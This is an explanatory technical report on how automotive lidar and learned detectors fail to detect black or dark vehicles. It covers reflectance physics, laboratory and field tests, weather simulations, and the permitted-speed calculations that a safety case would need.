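# Safety assurance for dark and hard-to-see vehicles in learned lidar perception

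## How lidar detectors work and how a dark vehicle gets missed

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light reflected from objects. Many automated vehicles carry lidars alongside cameras and radars, and use neural networks to turn the measured points into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A black car reflects only a small share of a lidar's near-infrared light, so the sensor tends to record fewer points from it than from a white car at the same distance, and sometimes records none. Engineers who want to argue that an automated vehicle is safe therefore have to address the cars from which its lidar records few or no points.

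In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bradford and the lidar manufacturer Valeo simulated an automated vehicle travelling at 95 km/h towards a black car stopped at the end of a traffic queue. They assumed that the black car reflects 4% of the laser light and a white car 80%. The lidar they modelled, a Velodyne HDL-64E, could detect the white car at 240 m but recorded no reflected pulses from the black car until it was about 60 m away.

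In the last 60 m, several steps have to succeed in quick succession. Enough pulses have to return, close enough together, for a detector to draw a box around them. The box has to score high enough to pass filtering. The planning software then has to treat it as a real obstacle and command the brakes, and the brakes have to stop the vehicle in the remaining distance.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

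Most automotive lidars fire short pulses from a laser diode and time how long each pulse takes to come back. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives the distance as r = cΔt/(2n), where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and n the refractive index of the air (about 1). The formula divides by 2 because the pulse travels out and back. For a car 60 m away, the delay is 0.4 microseconds.

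A lidar can time a returning pulse only if its photodetector can detect it. Received power rises with the reflectance of the surface and falls with the square of the distance. An eye-safety standard limits laser power, so manufacturers cannot simply raise it to compensate. A second type of lidar emits a continuous beam of varying frequency and measures speed as well as distance. Li and Ibanez-Guzman note that nearly the same power equation applies to this type, so a dark surface returns a weak signal to it too.

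If a pulse comes back strongly enough, the lidar records a return, which is a point with three coordinates and an intensity that indicates how much light arrived. A moving mirror or rotating housing sweeps the beams across the surroundings, and the points from one scan form a point cloud. The cloud contains only recorded returns, so a pulse that comes back too faint from a black bumper adds no point, just like a pulse that goes off into open sky.

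### How a learned detector finds a car

PointPillars is a convenient example of a learned detector because its design is simple and researchers still use it. Lang, Vora and colleagues developed it at the self-driving company nuTonomy (*PointPillars*, 2018). *PointPillars Backbone Type Selection For Fast and Accurate LiDAR Object Detection* (2022) reports that it had fallen to 229th place for cars on KITTI, a public benchmark of recorded driving, although variants of it were still among the best entries on newer benchmarks.

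The network first divides the ground into a grid of 16 cm squares and sorts the points into the vertical columns, or pillars, above them. In a typical HDL-64E scan, about 97% of the pillars are empty. Each point starts with four values (x, y, z and reflectance), and the software adds five more: its distance in each of the three directions from the average of the points in its pillar, and its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A small learned layer converts these nine values into 64 features, and the network keeps the highest value of each feature within the pillar. It then puts the results back in their places on the grid, with zeros for the empty pillars. This gives something like an aerial photograph with 64 colour channels, which Lang and colleagues call a pseudo-image.

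From here on the method is ordinary image recognition. Layers of filters combine each grid cell with its neighbours at several scales. The last stage compares the result with a dense set of template boxes, which for cars are 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, in two orientations. For each template, the network outputs corrections to the position, size and heading, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that a car is there. Several boxes often land on the same car, so the software keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. It also discards every box below a confidence threshold. The remaining boxes go to the motion planner, which sets the vehicle's path and speed, including whether it brakes.

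Training adjusts the network's weights until it gives high scores to boxes where annotators labelled cars, so it learns to recognise the patterns of points that cars usually produced in the training data. Engineers do set some limits by hand. In Lang and colleagues' setup, the grid for cars ends 70.4 m ahead of the lidar, so the network can't detect a car beyond that distance, however brightly it reflects.

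### How a hand-designed detector does it

Before neural networks, engineers wrote the detection rules by hand. These rules usually subtracted the background, grouped the remaining points into clusters and then classified the clusters. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm of this kind called Depth Clustering. It first removes the points that lie on flat, drivable ground. Then it groups the remaining points, using the geometry of neighbouring laser beams to judge whether two points belong to the same object, and treats each cluster as an obstacle. The algorithm needs no training data and can process a cloud of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core.

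The clustering method also produces much cruder output than a network does. *CODA* (2022) used the same method to search recorded drives for unusual road objects. Most of the clusters lay off the road, and the points alone were not enough to tell which objects mattered.

Bansal and colleagues argue that collision avoidance may not require telling obstacles apart, because a vehicle that stays out of the combined area of all obstacles avoids each of them. They hope to gain predictability. An engineer can work out from the algorithm's rules and the beam angles which obstacles it will detect under stated assumptions, which they consider out of reach for the neural networks used in driving. They accept that classification is still useful, for instance in predicting where another road user will go next.

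But both kinds of detector start from the same point cloud, so if the black car returned no points, there is nothing to put in a pillar or to cluster.

### Where the black car gets lost

In fog or at long range, the lidar may record nothing from a dark car. For *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues had five experts list what could go wrong in the parts of a lidar system and in its surroundings. One of the 136 entries is an object so dark that it returns no signal. When the team looked for such cases in a public set of Audi recordings, they found black signs that had left gaps in the point cloud. Most of the dark objects they found were moving cars, though, and they had trouble telling how degraded the data was for those.

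*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives a more direct example, recorded by a commercial automated driving system on a rainy day. A black car has almost no lidar points, while a white car beside it has a normal number. The paper's tests imitate this effect by deleting points on an object with a probability of one half, which is much milder than the recorded case. Retraining cannot fix the missing points because they are a limit of the sensor. A more sensitive lidar, more reflective paint, or a sensor that works on a different principle might help.

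At closer range, the lidar may record a handful of points from a dark vehicle, but too few for the network to predict a box with confidence. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) reports that recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, rises with the average number of points per object, most noticeably below 100 points. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a much stronger detector, which runs after the drive has ended and so, unlike an onboard detector, can use later scans to find an object in an earlier one. It completely missed only about 5,100 of 1.03 million labelled vehicles. Among labelled objects of all types that it completely missed, half had fewer than 5 points and 90% had fewer than 24.

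The brightness of the points may matter as well as their number. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) compares five detectors on two driving datasets. In both datasets, the number of points on an object was among the strongest predictors of whether a detector found it, and in one of them the average intensity of those points ranked second. Black cars return fewer and dimmer points, so both factors could make them harder to detect. But these are correlations, and intensity also varies with distance and weather, so they do not isolate the effect of paint.

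A missed car is the network's error if a better detector could have found it in the same points, and the sensor's limit if not. In the simulation by Alavi and colleagues, the software detected the black car in nearly every case where the lidar had recorded points from it, so the misses beyond 60 m were due to the sensor. At longer distances, the software also failed to detect the white car, even though that car returned plenty of light. Alavi and colleagues do not explain why. The software may use a grid that does not extend far enough, like the one in PointPillars, but this is a guess.

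Training on more objects with few lidar points can increase false positives, even though it seems the obvious remedy when the network is at fault for a miss. *BEVDetNet* (2021) describes a detector whose misses were mainly objects with few points. Adding more such objects to the training data led it to report more objects that were not there.

The network can also draw a correct box around a vehicle and then discard it because its confidence is below the threshold. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran four separately trained PointPillars networks. They kept car boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1 and required at least three of the four networks to agree. The remaining boxes matched 85.8% of the labelled cars in KITTI but only 39.8% in nuScenes, another public set of recordings. I would not use the nuScenes figure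 to estimate how often cars in the vehicle's path are missed, because it counts every labelled car, however distant or hidden, and the nuScenes networks had only about half their usual training.

Patel and Jung then added a stricter filter, meant to keep wrong boxes to 1% of those accepted. When they chose a filter setting in one condition, such as near distance, and applied it in another, the settings that still met the 1% limit let through at most 29% of the correct boxes. Each correct box that the filter rejects is a car that the planner never receives. The sensor captured enough data to detect these cars, so the fault lies in the network's scoring or the engineers' choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some real cars but also admits phantom ones, which may make the vehicle brake. Another option is to improve the scoring. *GACE* (2023) points out that detectors make little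 use of geometric clues, such as how the points lie inside a box, when scoring whether an object is real.

A lidar system may detect a dark vehicle too late for the car carrying it to stop. Alavi and colleagues assume that a car can brake at 10 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. From 95 km/h, this gives stopping distances of about 35 m and 70 m, excluding computing time. If a black car first appears in the lidar data at 60 m, the approaching vehicle can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one, even if the network detects the car in the first scan that contains it. On the wet road, the sensor's range is too short for the speed, so the vehicle has to slow down or carry a lidar with a longer range. Each second of delay in detection adds another 26 m to the distance needed to stop.

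Software downstream of the detector can ignore an obstacle that the detector reported. In a survey of fatal crashes, Bansal and colleagues list one in which the perception system gave a pedestrian unstable, low-confidence classifications and then disregarded the pedestrian. A dark car that is detected in one scan and missed in the next might be ignored in the same way. More lidar returns would probably steady the detections, but the decision to ignore an unsteady object comes from the tracking and planning rules, so engineers have to correct it there.

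A test scores a detector against labels, so a car without a label cannot count as a miss. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolbox for training and testing detectors, generally treats a nuScenes label as valid only if the box contains at least one lidar or radar point. An alternative setting in its *nuscenes dataset* module considers only lidar points, so it drops a car with no lidar points even if the radar detected it. Such a filter makes sense for training, because a network can learn little from an empty box, but in a safety test it removes exactly the cars that returned nothing. This problem comes from the test's labels rather than the sensor or the network, and it can be fixed by labeling vehicles from another source, such as camera images, and keeping those labels in the count.

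### What a safety case has to cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driving system, the stated use includes an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its engineers designed it for. Alavi and colleagues cite a manufacturer whose approved system is limited to 95 km/h and is unavailable at night and in fog, rain or snow. A manufacturer can hardly use such limits to keep its system from encountering black cars.

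ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken, adds the idea of a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Dark paint is a natural candidate, particularly in combination with distance or a wet road, but it has yet to be shown to lead to such behaviour. Patel and Jung make the same reservation about rain and long distance in their study.

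The first question for dark and hard-to-see vehicles is what evidence can support a safety claim about them when the worst cases may leave no points in the recordings and no labels in the tests. The second is whether a hand-designed detector can check a learned one. The hand-designed detector might catch a car that returned enough points to form a cluster but that the network scored too low. If the car returned no points, both detectors will report a clear road. This is a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly separate channels fail for the same reason.

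## Laboratory measurements of dark surfaces

Laboratories can measure how much laser light a black surface sends back, and a short calculation converts this measurement into a detection range. The calculation assumes a flat, matt surface in clear air, so the result may be inaccurate for a polished car in damp air.

### The range law

Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, derives the received power in steps, starting with a lidar pulse of power P that lands entirely on one surface. The surface reflects a share ρ of the light, its reflectance. A diffuse surface, such as matt paper, scatters the reflected light in every direction in front of it. The intensity heading back to the lidar is then ρP cos θ / π, where θ is the incidence angle, the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface.

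The receiver's lens has an area A. At a distance R it catches light in proportion to A/R², because the light spreads out as it travels. Multiplying the two terms gives the received power:

P_r = PρA cos θ / (πR²)

This leaves out losses in the optics and the air. The lidar registers a return only if the signal exceeds a threshold, which Guo sets at five times the standard deviation of the noise so that noise alone rarely triggers it. At the maximum range, the received power equals this threshold, so the maximum range varies with the square root of ρ cos θ.

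A lidar that reaches 200 m on a white surface with 80% reflectance would reach only about 45 m on a black surface with 4% reflectance, because the black surface returns one twentieth of the light and range scales with the square root of reflectance. The simulation by Alavi and colleagues, which used the same two reflectances, gave a similar drop, from 240 m to 60 m. For the same reason, doubling the laser's power would extend the range on the black surface only from 45 m to 63 m.

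Guo defines the maximum range, 45 m for the black surface, as the distance at which the lidar registers half of its pulses. If the noise follows a normal distribution, as Guo assumes, the lidar would register about 84% of pulses at 41 m and 16% at 50 m. A black car near the limit would therefore appear as a thin scatter of points that changes from scan to scan.

The law also holds only for surfaces wider than the laser spot. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (Schwab and Kolbe, 2026) gives a more general equation, in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance and rises with the area the laser lights up. On a large surface, the lit area grows with the square of the distance, which cancels two of the four powers. On an object smaller than the spot, the lit area stays the same, so the signal fades much faster with distance. Automotive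 laser beams typically widen by about a milliradian, or 10 cm per 100 m. A car door fills a spot of that size, but a roof rail may not.

Another simplification is that the noise is the same for every surface. In daylight, some of the noise comes from sunlight reflected by the target, and a black target reflects less of it. In Guo's model, the lower noise reduces the threshold, so the lidar might detect a black car somewhat beyond 45 m in bright sun.

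The specifications of a survey lidar offer a quick check of the square-root law. Jeffries, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *Toward open benchmark tests for automotive lidars, year 1*, list the lidar's stated range as 120 m on surfaces with 20% reflectance and 250 m on surfaces with 90%. Given the first range, the law predicts 255 m for the second. This is close to the stated 250 m, but the manufacturer may have used the same law to calculate one range from the other.

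### Fog and glossy paint

Air absorbs and scatters some of the light on the way out and again on the way back. In Guo's full equation, each trip multiplies the power by e^(−αR), where α measures how strongly the air dims the beam. As an illustration, take a thin fog that removes about 0.5% of the light per metre (α = 0.005). For the same lidar as before, the range law gives these distances:

| Reflectance | Clear air, surface face-on | Clear air, surface tilted 60° | Thin fog, surface face-on |
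|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 m | 141 m | 113 m |
| 10% | 71 m | 50 m | 54 m |
| 4% | 45 m | 32 m | 37 m |

The fog reduces the range by 43% for the white surface but only 17% for the black one, because the light from the black surface crosses less air. The calculation does not include the light that real fog scatters straight back into the receiver.

The column for tilted surfaces applies only to matt surfaces. A car body has a glossy clear coat, which reflects part of the light like a mirror. A lidar's laser and receiver sit in almost the same place, so the receiver catches this reflection only when the beam hits the surface almost perpendicularly.

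*InvRGB+L* (2025), which describes a method for reconstructing scenes from camera and lidar data, includes a simple demonstration using scans of a glossy whiteboard and a matt wall from various distances and angles. The strongest returns from the whiteboard clustered where the beam was perpendicular to it, while the wall returned light fairly evenly across all angles.

Gloss probably matters more for black paint than for white. The layer under a black car's clear coat scatters so little light that the mirror reflection may make up much of the reflected light. A laboratory that includes this reflection in its reflectance figure would then overstate what a lidar receives from a tilted panel. Block, Hays and colleagues (2022) note in *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems* that black cars can become invisible to lidar in certain orientations, which fits this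 explanation.

The curves of a real car may help a little, since a small patch of bodywork will often face the lidar squarely. But a small patch returns only a few points, and learned detectors often miss objects with so few points.

### Paint colour and near-infrared reflectance

People see a car's colour in visible light, roughly 400 to 700 nm, while most automotive lidars work at around 905 nm and some at 1550 nm. A pigment can absorb nearly all visible light and still reflect strongly at 905 nm, so a car that looks black may not be dark to a lidar. However, carbon black, the traditional black pigment, absorbs strongly at both visible and lidar wavelengths.

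Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed sheets of the same paper in eight colours about 2.4 m from two lidars operating at 903 and 905 nm (*Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*). Red, green, blue, cyan, yellow and purple sheets returned light of similar intensity, while black returned clearly weaker light than white. Hue therefore made little difference at these wavelengths, at least for these sheets, but the test did not include dark blue or dark grey car paint.

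*White paper on LiDAR performance against selected Automotive Paints* (Lee, Hibbard and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 13 car-paint panels with three lidar models. The team chose paints common on cars in Singapore to help the country's regulators set realistic test standards. Darker paints generally gave lower average intensity than lighter ones.

Average intensity ranks the paints, but it isn't enough to determine a detection range. Schwab and Kolbe point out that manufacturers usually rescale the measured intensity without disclosing how, so laboratories have to calibrate each lidar against targets of known reflectance. The average may also be biased. If a panel is so dark that some pulses never register, the average leaves those pulses out, and the paint seems easier to detect than it is.

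Several groups have tried to make black paint that reflects lidar light. Block and colleagues mixed metal particles into standard black car paint. They measured the reflectance of their samples at 905 nm and then scanned them with a commercial lidar. The particles made the paint easier to detect at every distance and angle the group tested.

The American Chemical Society's *Chemists develop highly reflective black paint to make objects more visible* (2024) describes a new black pigment made by Chang-Min Yoon and colleagues. They coated fragments of glass with titanium dioxide, a white material, and etched the glass away with acid. A chemical treatment then turned the hollow shells black but left them highly reflective. Two commercial lidars easily recognised the finished paint, but neither readily detected a comparison paint made with carbon black.

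The trade publication European Coatings reports that a two-layer black coating made with a special dye reflects less than 5% of visible light, but 67.8% at 905 nm and 48.8% at 1550 nm. By the range law, a 905 nm lidar that can detect an 80% reflective surface at up to 200 m would detect this coating at up to 184 m. A 1550 nm lidar with the same range on the 80% surface would detect it at up to 156 m.

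Li and Ibanez-Guzman explain that eye-safety rules allow more laser power at 1550 nm, which can extend the lidar's range. However, water in the air absorbs more light at that wavelength, and the detectors cost more. A reflectance figure is useful in a safety case only if it applies to the wavelength of the vehicle's lidar, so a figure for visible light is nearly useless.

Reflective black coatings help only with the cars that have them. Manufacturers of automated vehicles can't choose the paint on other people's cars, and cars with carbon-black paint will be on the road for many years. A safety case therefore has to assume that cars with the worst existing paints are still in traffic.

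### A systematic search for lidar hazards

Zendel and colleagues, whose list of 136 lidar hazards includes very dark objects, used a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In a HAZOP, analysts divide a system into parts and list the parameters of each part, such as the intensity of a light source or the transparency of an object. They then combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "part of", and work out what each combination could mean in practice.

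Zendel and colleagues applied a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to a generic lidar, covering the laser emitter, the objects in the scene, the receiver and other parts. They started from an existing HAZOP of stereo cameras and linked each lidar hazard to a camera hazard.

Entry 476 combines an object's reflectance with the word "no" to describe an object too dark to return a signal. The linked camera hazard is an object too dark to show texture or shading. A dark object could therefore cause problems for the lidar and the camera at once, although paint that is dark in visible light may not be dark at 905 nm.

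A list like this helps engineers avoid overlooking a hazard, but it doesn't show how often the hazard occurs or how dark an object has to be to cause it. Zendel and colleagues therefore reproduced some entries in a laboratory. They used a Livox Mid-100, a low-cost automotive lidar released in 2019 with a maximum range of 260 m, and placed test objects about 2.5 m in front of it in a dark room. For entry 476, they tested a very black matt paint and an ordinary black acrylic spray, each face-on and at 45°.

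Each black surface produced as many points as the reference surface, but many of the points were at the wrong distance. The team counted a point as an outlier if its distance from the true surface was more than four times the normal scatter. With the matt paint, 91% of points were outliers face-on and 43% at 45°. The average error face-on was 2.2 cm. The acrylic spray gave no outliers face-on but 53% at 45°, so the team suspected that this paint reflects partly like a mirror.

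In the test by Wang and colleagues, one lidar also measured black paper as about 2 cm nearer than the other colours, but the other lidar showed no such shift. The error may therefore depend on the lidar, and 2 cm hardly matters for braking.

The black surfaces were likely to stay visible under these conditions. By the range law, a surface at 2.5 m returns 576 times as much light as the same surface at 60 m. Zendel and colleagues also combined all the points recorded over 8 seconds, then thinned them to an even 2 mm grid, so a surface could still fill the grid even if it failed to return some of the pulses. A car at 95 km/h travels about 210 m in 8 seconds, so an onboard detector has to work with far less data.

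Engineers also cannot simply scale the intensity measured at 2.5 m to road distances. *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that intensity departs from the inverse-square law at close range, and its correction method uses only points more than 6 m away. The 2.5 m tests are useful evidence about the effects of angle and surface finish, but they do not show the distance at which lidar stops detecting a black surface.

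### Dark objects in the Audi recordings

Zendel and colleagues searched A2D2, a dataset of Audi recordings, by running image classifiers on about 41,000 camera frames to find those with visible problems. They then inspected the matching point clouds by hand.

The classifiers flagged 125 frames for underexposure, meaning part of the image was too dark. The inspectors found no real camera problem in 31 of these frames and no lidar degradation in another 42. They rated the lidar degradation as low in 38 and high in the other 14. All the recordings in A2D2 were made in well-lit daylight, so the underexposure came from dark objects.

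The 14 frames are real cases in which a dark object degraded both the camera image and the lidar data. The objects include black signs as well as cars. The team gave a low rating when it couldn't judge a moving car's points, so some of the 38 low ratings may understate serious losses on dark cars.

Dividing 14 by 41,000 would not give a failure rate either. The team examined the lidar data only where the camera image already looked wrong, so it would have missed a car that was dark at 905 nm but looked normal in the image. Audi had also filtered the point clouds before publishing them, and the recordings include no night driving, when cameras have more trouble with dark objects.

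### A model car between black walls

*Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (Lötscher, Baumann et al., 2023) compared three sensors on the same dark material and then tested them in a driving task. The task used a one-tenth-scale autonomous race car on a track walled with PVC exhaust tubes, some matt white and some diffuse black.

The first experiment measured how much light the tubes reflected, using a red laser at 632.8 nm. The white tubes reflected 7.9% or 9.5%, depending on the polarisation of the light (the direction in which its waves vibrate). The black tubes reflected 4.7% or 0.3%. White material normally reflects much more than this in total, so the detector probably caught only part of the scattered light. The measurements also used visible light, while the lidar works in the near-infrared, so they are a weak basis for checking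 the range law.

The team then placed each sensor at known distances from the tubes and recorded for 10 seconds at a time. The lidar, a Hokuyo UST-10LX that scans in a single plane, had a range of 10 m on the white tubes, which is the maximum its manufacturer specifies, but only 3 m on the black tubes.

The radar reached 7 m on the white tubes and 7.5 m on the black ones, and the depth camera reached 6 m on both. But the radar reported more false points at short distances from the black tubes, and the depth camera was off by 61 cm on average at 6 m from the white ones.

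The lidar measured distances to black surfaces accurately up to 3 m but produced no usable measurements beyond that. A system that monitors for growing errors would not detect this kind of failure, so it would need to check for missing points.

In the driving test, the car did ten laps of an oval track with white walls on one half and black walls on the other. The software used the depth camera or radar to fill in directions for which the lidar had no data. The average lap took 7.729 seconds with lidar alone, 7.686 seconds with lidar and the depth camera, and 8.011 seconds with lidar and radar. Laps with the radar therefore took about 4% longer than laps with the depth camera, although the paper reports a difference of 12%.

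Lötscher and colleagues take these results as evidence that poor reflection harms localisation (working out where the car is) and control (steering it along its path). The lap times only weakly support this, because the 0.043-second gain from the depth camera is smaller than the normal variation between laps, and adding the radar worsened the results. The team also reported no laps on a fully white track, which would have shown how much the black walls affected lap times. Lap time is also an indirect measure of localisation, since a car can be somewhat unsure of its position and still drive quickly.

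The car could localise with lidar alone partly because half of the walls were still white and because localisation can combine many measurements. Detecting a black car stopped in the lane is harder, because it is not on any map and white walls elsewhere do not reveal it. The drop from 10 m to 3 m is therefore the most applicable result for road safety, although even this was measured with a small single-plane lidar and plastic tubes.

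### Tests at road distances

Jeffries and colleagues tested eight automotive lidars in a field in Florida in 2022, at distances of 5 to 200 m. The targets were flat matt panels with 10% reflectance, 15 cm wide and 80 cm high, about the size of a small child seen from the side. The manufacturers advertised maximum ranges of 100 to 200 m. The farthest panel that each lidar detected was between 25 and 120 m away, with an average of about 50 m.

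Manufacturers often state a range without giving the reflectance it applies to. If the advertised ranges were for surfaces with 80% reflectance, the range law would predict 35 to 71 m for these panels. The measured average falls within this span, but the individual lidars varied too much for this to confirm the law.

The size of the panels is part of the problem. Some lidars have 2° between neighbouring beams, which leaves a vertical gap of about 1.7 m at 50 m, so an 80 cm panel can fall between beams however reflective it is. A car is much larger and would intercept more beams, but black paint may reflect less than half as much as the panels did. Including white panels of the same size would have separated the effect of size from that of reflectivity.

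Jeffries and colleagues also used a lenient detection threshold of 20 points in 100 scans, or one point every five scans. Beyond 50 m, the panels typically produced fewer than two points per scan. A learned detector would be unlikely to produce a high-confidence bounding box from so few points, so its range on such a panel would be shorter than the sensor's.

In a second round, the team placed highly reflective traffic signs and barriers next to the panels. The number of points on the panels fell by 24% across all lidars, and one lidar's farthest detection fell from 90 m to 45 m. This could matter for black cars, which are often near road signs and have reflectors and number plates. These bright parts might make it harder for the lidar to register the dark paint around them, but they might also help it detect the car if no other part returns any light. Tests on painted panels cannot show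 which effect is stronger.

More recent work has improved measurement methods. *Methods to evaluate 3D lidars used for automated driving* (Rachakonda, Mane and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed with a common data-recording system and procedures for testing automotive lidars in a static environment. The draft standard ISO 13228 covers range precision, point density and blooming (the spread of a bright reflection into neighbouring points), and sets requirements for diffuse test targets. Shared procedures should make it easier to compare lidars. But a diffuse target represents matt black paint, and a lidar that passes a test with one may still fail to detect a glossy black door at 45°.

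Schwab and Kolbe measured surfaces both in the laboratory and on real streets. To find out under which conditions a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar measures intensity accurately enough, they first scanned a panel with four strips of known reflectance, the darkest at 4.3%, from different distances and angles. They then drove a car with five of these lidars four times through four streets in Ingolstadt, Germany, and used a detailed 3D model of the streets to match 312.4 million laser beams to 6,368 individual objects. This gave them repeated measurements of the same surfaces from many distances and angles, which are hard to get in a bench test.

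The model contains buildings, signs, road surfaces and other fixed objects, but not cars. The lidar is an old design, already widely used in 2017, so the results may not apply to current sensors. For a safety case, the most useful next step would be to apply the same approach to black cars parked in a mapped street, using the lidar that the manufacturer intends to use. The team should scan the cars clean, wet and dirty, at several angles and at distances of 30 to 100 m. Dust might make a glossy black panel easier to detect by scattering light back towards the lidar, while a film of water might make it harder to detect. The team should report the number of points on the car in each scan, including scans with none, because a vehicle cannot wait for 8 seconds of data before braking.

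## Simulations of black cars, weather and stopping distance

A simulation can place the same black car at any distance, in fog or snow of a chosen density, and calculate whether an approaching vehicle could stop. Such tests would be slow and sometimes dangerous on a real road. Alavi and colleagues, whose simulated lidar lost the black car beyond about 60 m, first counted the lidar points on a black car and a white car in bad weather. They then ran a learned detector on simulated point clouds, and finally calculated the highest speed from which the approaching vehicle could still stop.

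### How the simulation makes a point cloud

The scene comes from Carla, an open-source driving simulator. For each laser pulse, Carla traces a straight ray to the first surface it meets and records the position, the angle of incidence and the object hit. It sends these points to ROS2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework for exchanging data between robot programs, where the team's own lidar model calculates how much light would return from each pulse.

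The model applies the range law and reduces the power further for the weather. It then adds false points for light that droplets or particles scatter back to the lidar. Finally, it deletes every point whose power is below the lidar's detection threshold. The detector receives the remaining points without the object names. The team keeps a second copy with the names to count how many points, if any, are on the car.

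The weather formulas come from the team's companion paper, *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025). Each formula converts an everyday measure, such as visibility or rainfall in millimetres per hour, into the dimming coefficient α. For fog with a visibility of 100 m, α is 0.039 per metre. In that fog, a pulse that travels to a car 23 m away and back keeps about 17% of the power it would have in clear air.

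### A black car at 23 m

In the first stage, the car stood 23 m ahead of a simulated Valeo lidar, and the team averaged the number of points over 100 scans.

The black car returned slightly fewer points than the white one, but the number stayed steady even in heavy rain. Alavi and colleagues think the missing pulses hit the bodywork at shallow angles, where black paint, unlike white, returns too little light to detect.

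In fog, the black car at 23 m lost all its lidar points once visibility fell below 140 m. In the companion paper, a white car at the same distance kept nearly all its points until visibility fell to about 40 m. A person could easily see either car at 23 m when visibility is 140 m, so the lidar would lose the black car well before a human driver did.

The black car disappeared at a snowfall of 10 mm/h and the white car at 28 mm/h. For each car, the number of points collapsed over an increase of about 2 mm/h. Both rates are extreme, since 5 mm/h already counts as heavy snowfall. Dust removed points at higher visibilities than fog did because, at the same visibility, it dims the beam by about a quarter more.

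The results for polluted air are hard to believe. Alavi and colleagues report that 40 µg/m³ of fine particles, a level measured in Stuttgart in the winter of 2019, already affects the detection of a black car. At this level, the companion paper's formula gives an α of 0.038, almost the same as for fog with a visibility of 100 m. Drivers in Stuttgart would have noticed air that thick, especially since fine soot dims visible light more than the lidar's near-infrared light. The formula probably overstates the effect many times over, and a safety case should not use it until someone has checked it against measurements.

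### Detection from 10 to 150 m

For the second stage, the team switched to a simulated Velodyne HDL-64E lidar and used pretrained detectors from OpenPCDet, an open-source collection of detection software. These detectors were trained on recordings from the same lidar model. The team placed the black car at distances from 10 to 150 m in each type of weather.

Bad weather shortened the 60 m range further, but the detector still found the car in nearly every case where it returned points.

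This success may be partly due to how the simulation works. *Beyond the Snowflakes* lists the HDL-64E's average beam spacing as about 0.17° horizontally and 0.4° vertically. At 60 m, about 35 pulses would hit the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. In the simulation, the whole car has the same reflectance and the threshold is fixed, so these pulses pass or fail almost together, and the detector gets roughly 35 points or none. Of the objects missed completely by the offline detector described earlier, 90% had fewer than 24 points, so 35 may well be enough.

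The simulation largely leaves out the distances near maximum range where a real lidar would record only a few scattered points. Its finding that the sensor caused almost all the misses may therefore overstate how well the detector would work on the road.

### From detection range to permitted speed

A vehicle travelling at speed v covers a distance vt during a delay t, before its brakes act. Braking at a steady deceleration a then takes another v²/(2a). To stop for a stationary car that the lidar first detects at distance R, the vehicle needs

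vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

and the highest permitted speed is therefore

v = a(√(t² + 2R/a) − t).

With no delay, this reduces to √(2aR). At a range of 45 m and the study's dry-road deceleration of 10 m/s², the vehicle can travel at up to 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. On a wet road, at 5 m/s², it can travel at up to 76 km/h.

The table gives permitted speeds in km/h for three detection ranges. The simulated Velodyne has a range of 60 m in clear air and 16.8 m in fog with a visibility of 50 m. The 45 m range comes from the earlier example of a lidar that reaches 200 m on white paint. It probably suits the simulated Valeo lidar too, because the Valeo's range of 23 m in fog with a visibility of 140 m implies a clear-air range of about 44 m on black paint.

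| Detection range | Dry, no delay | Dry, 0.5 s | Dry, 1 s | Wet, no delay | Wet, 0.5 s | Wet, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 125 | 108 | 94 | 88 | 80 | 72 |
| 45 m | 108 | 91 | 78 | 76 | 68 | 60 |
| 16.8 m | 66 | 50 | 39 | 47 | 39 | 32 |

At 45 m, a half-second delay lowers the permitted speed by 17 km/h on a dry road and 8 km/h on a wet one. The reduction is larger on the dry road because the vehicle is travelling faster and covers more ground during the delay.

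A delay of half a second is realistic. An HDL-64E turning ten times a second takes 0.1 seconds per scan. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2025) reports that four research detectors needed 0.03 to 0.09 seconds to process a scan. If the tracking software waits for three scans that agree, it adds another 0.2 seconds. The brakes also need time to build pressure.

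Alavi and colleagues left out the delay and used the theoretical detection range, the farthest distance at which a single pulse hitting the surface head-on would register. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, they put the highest safe speed at 66 km/h on a dry road and 33 km/h on a wet one. The dry-road speed implies a detection range of 16.8 m, close to the 16 m that their threshold and fog formula give.

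The printed wet-road limit of 33 km/h does not follow from the stated deceleration of 5 m/s², at which a distance of 16.8 m permits 47 km/h. The printed limit is exactly half the dry figure, but halving the deceleration should divide the speed by √2. The team's other wet-road limit, 55 km/h for a black car in some of the harsher weather, may contain the same error. With a visibility of 1,000 m, the Velodyne would detect a black car at about 48 m, which permits 111 km/h on a dry road and 79 km/h on a wet one, and 55 is about half of 111. Perhaps the team used a lower wet-road deceleration than it states, but either way the printed limits are conservative.

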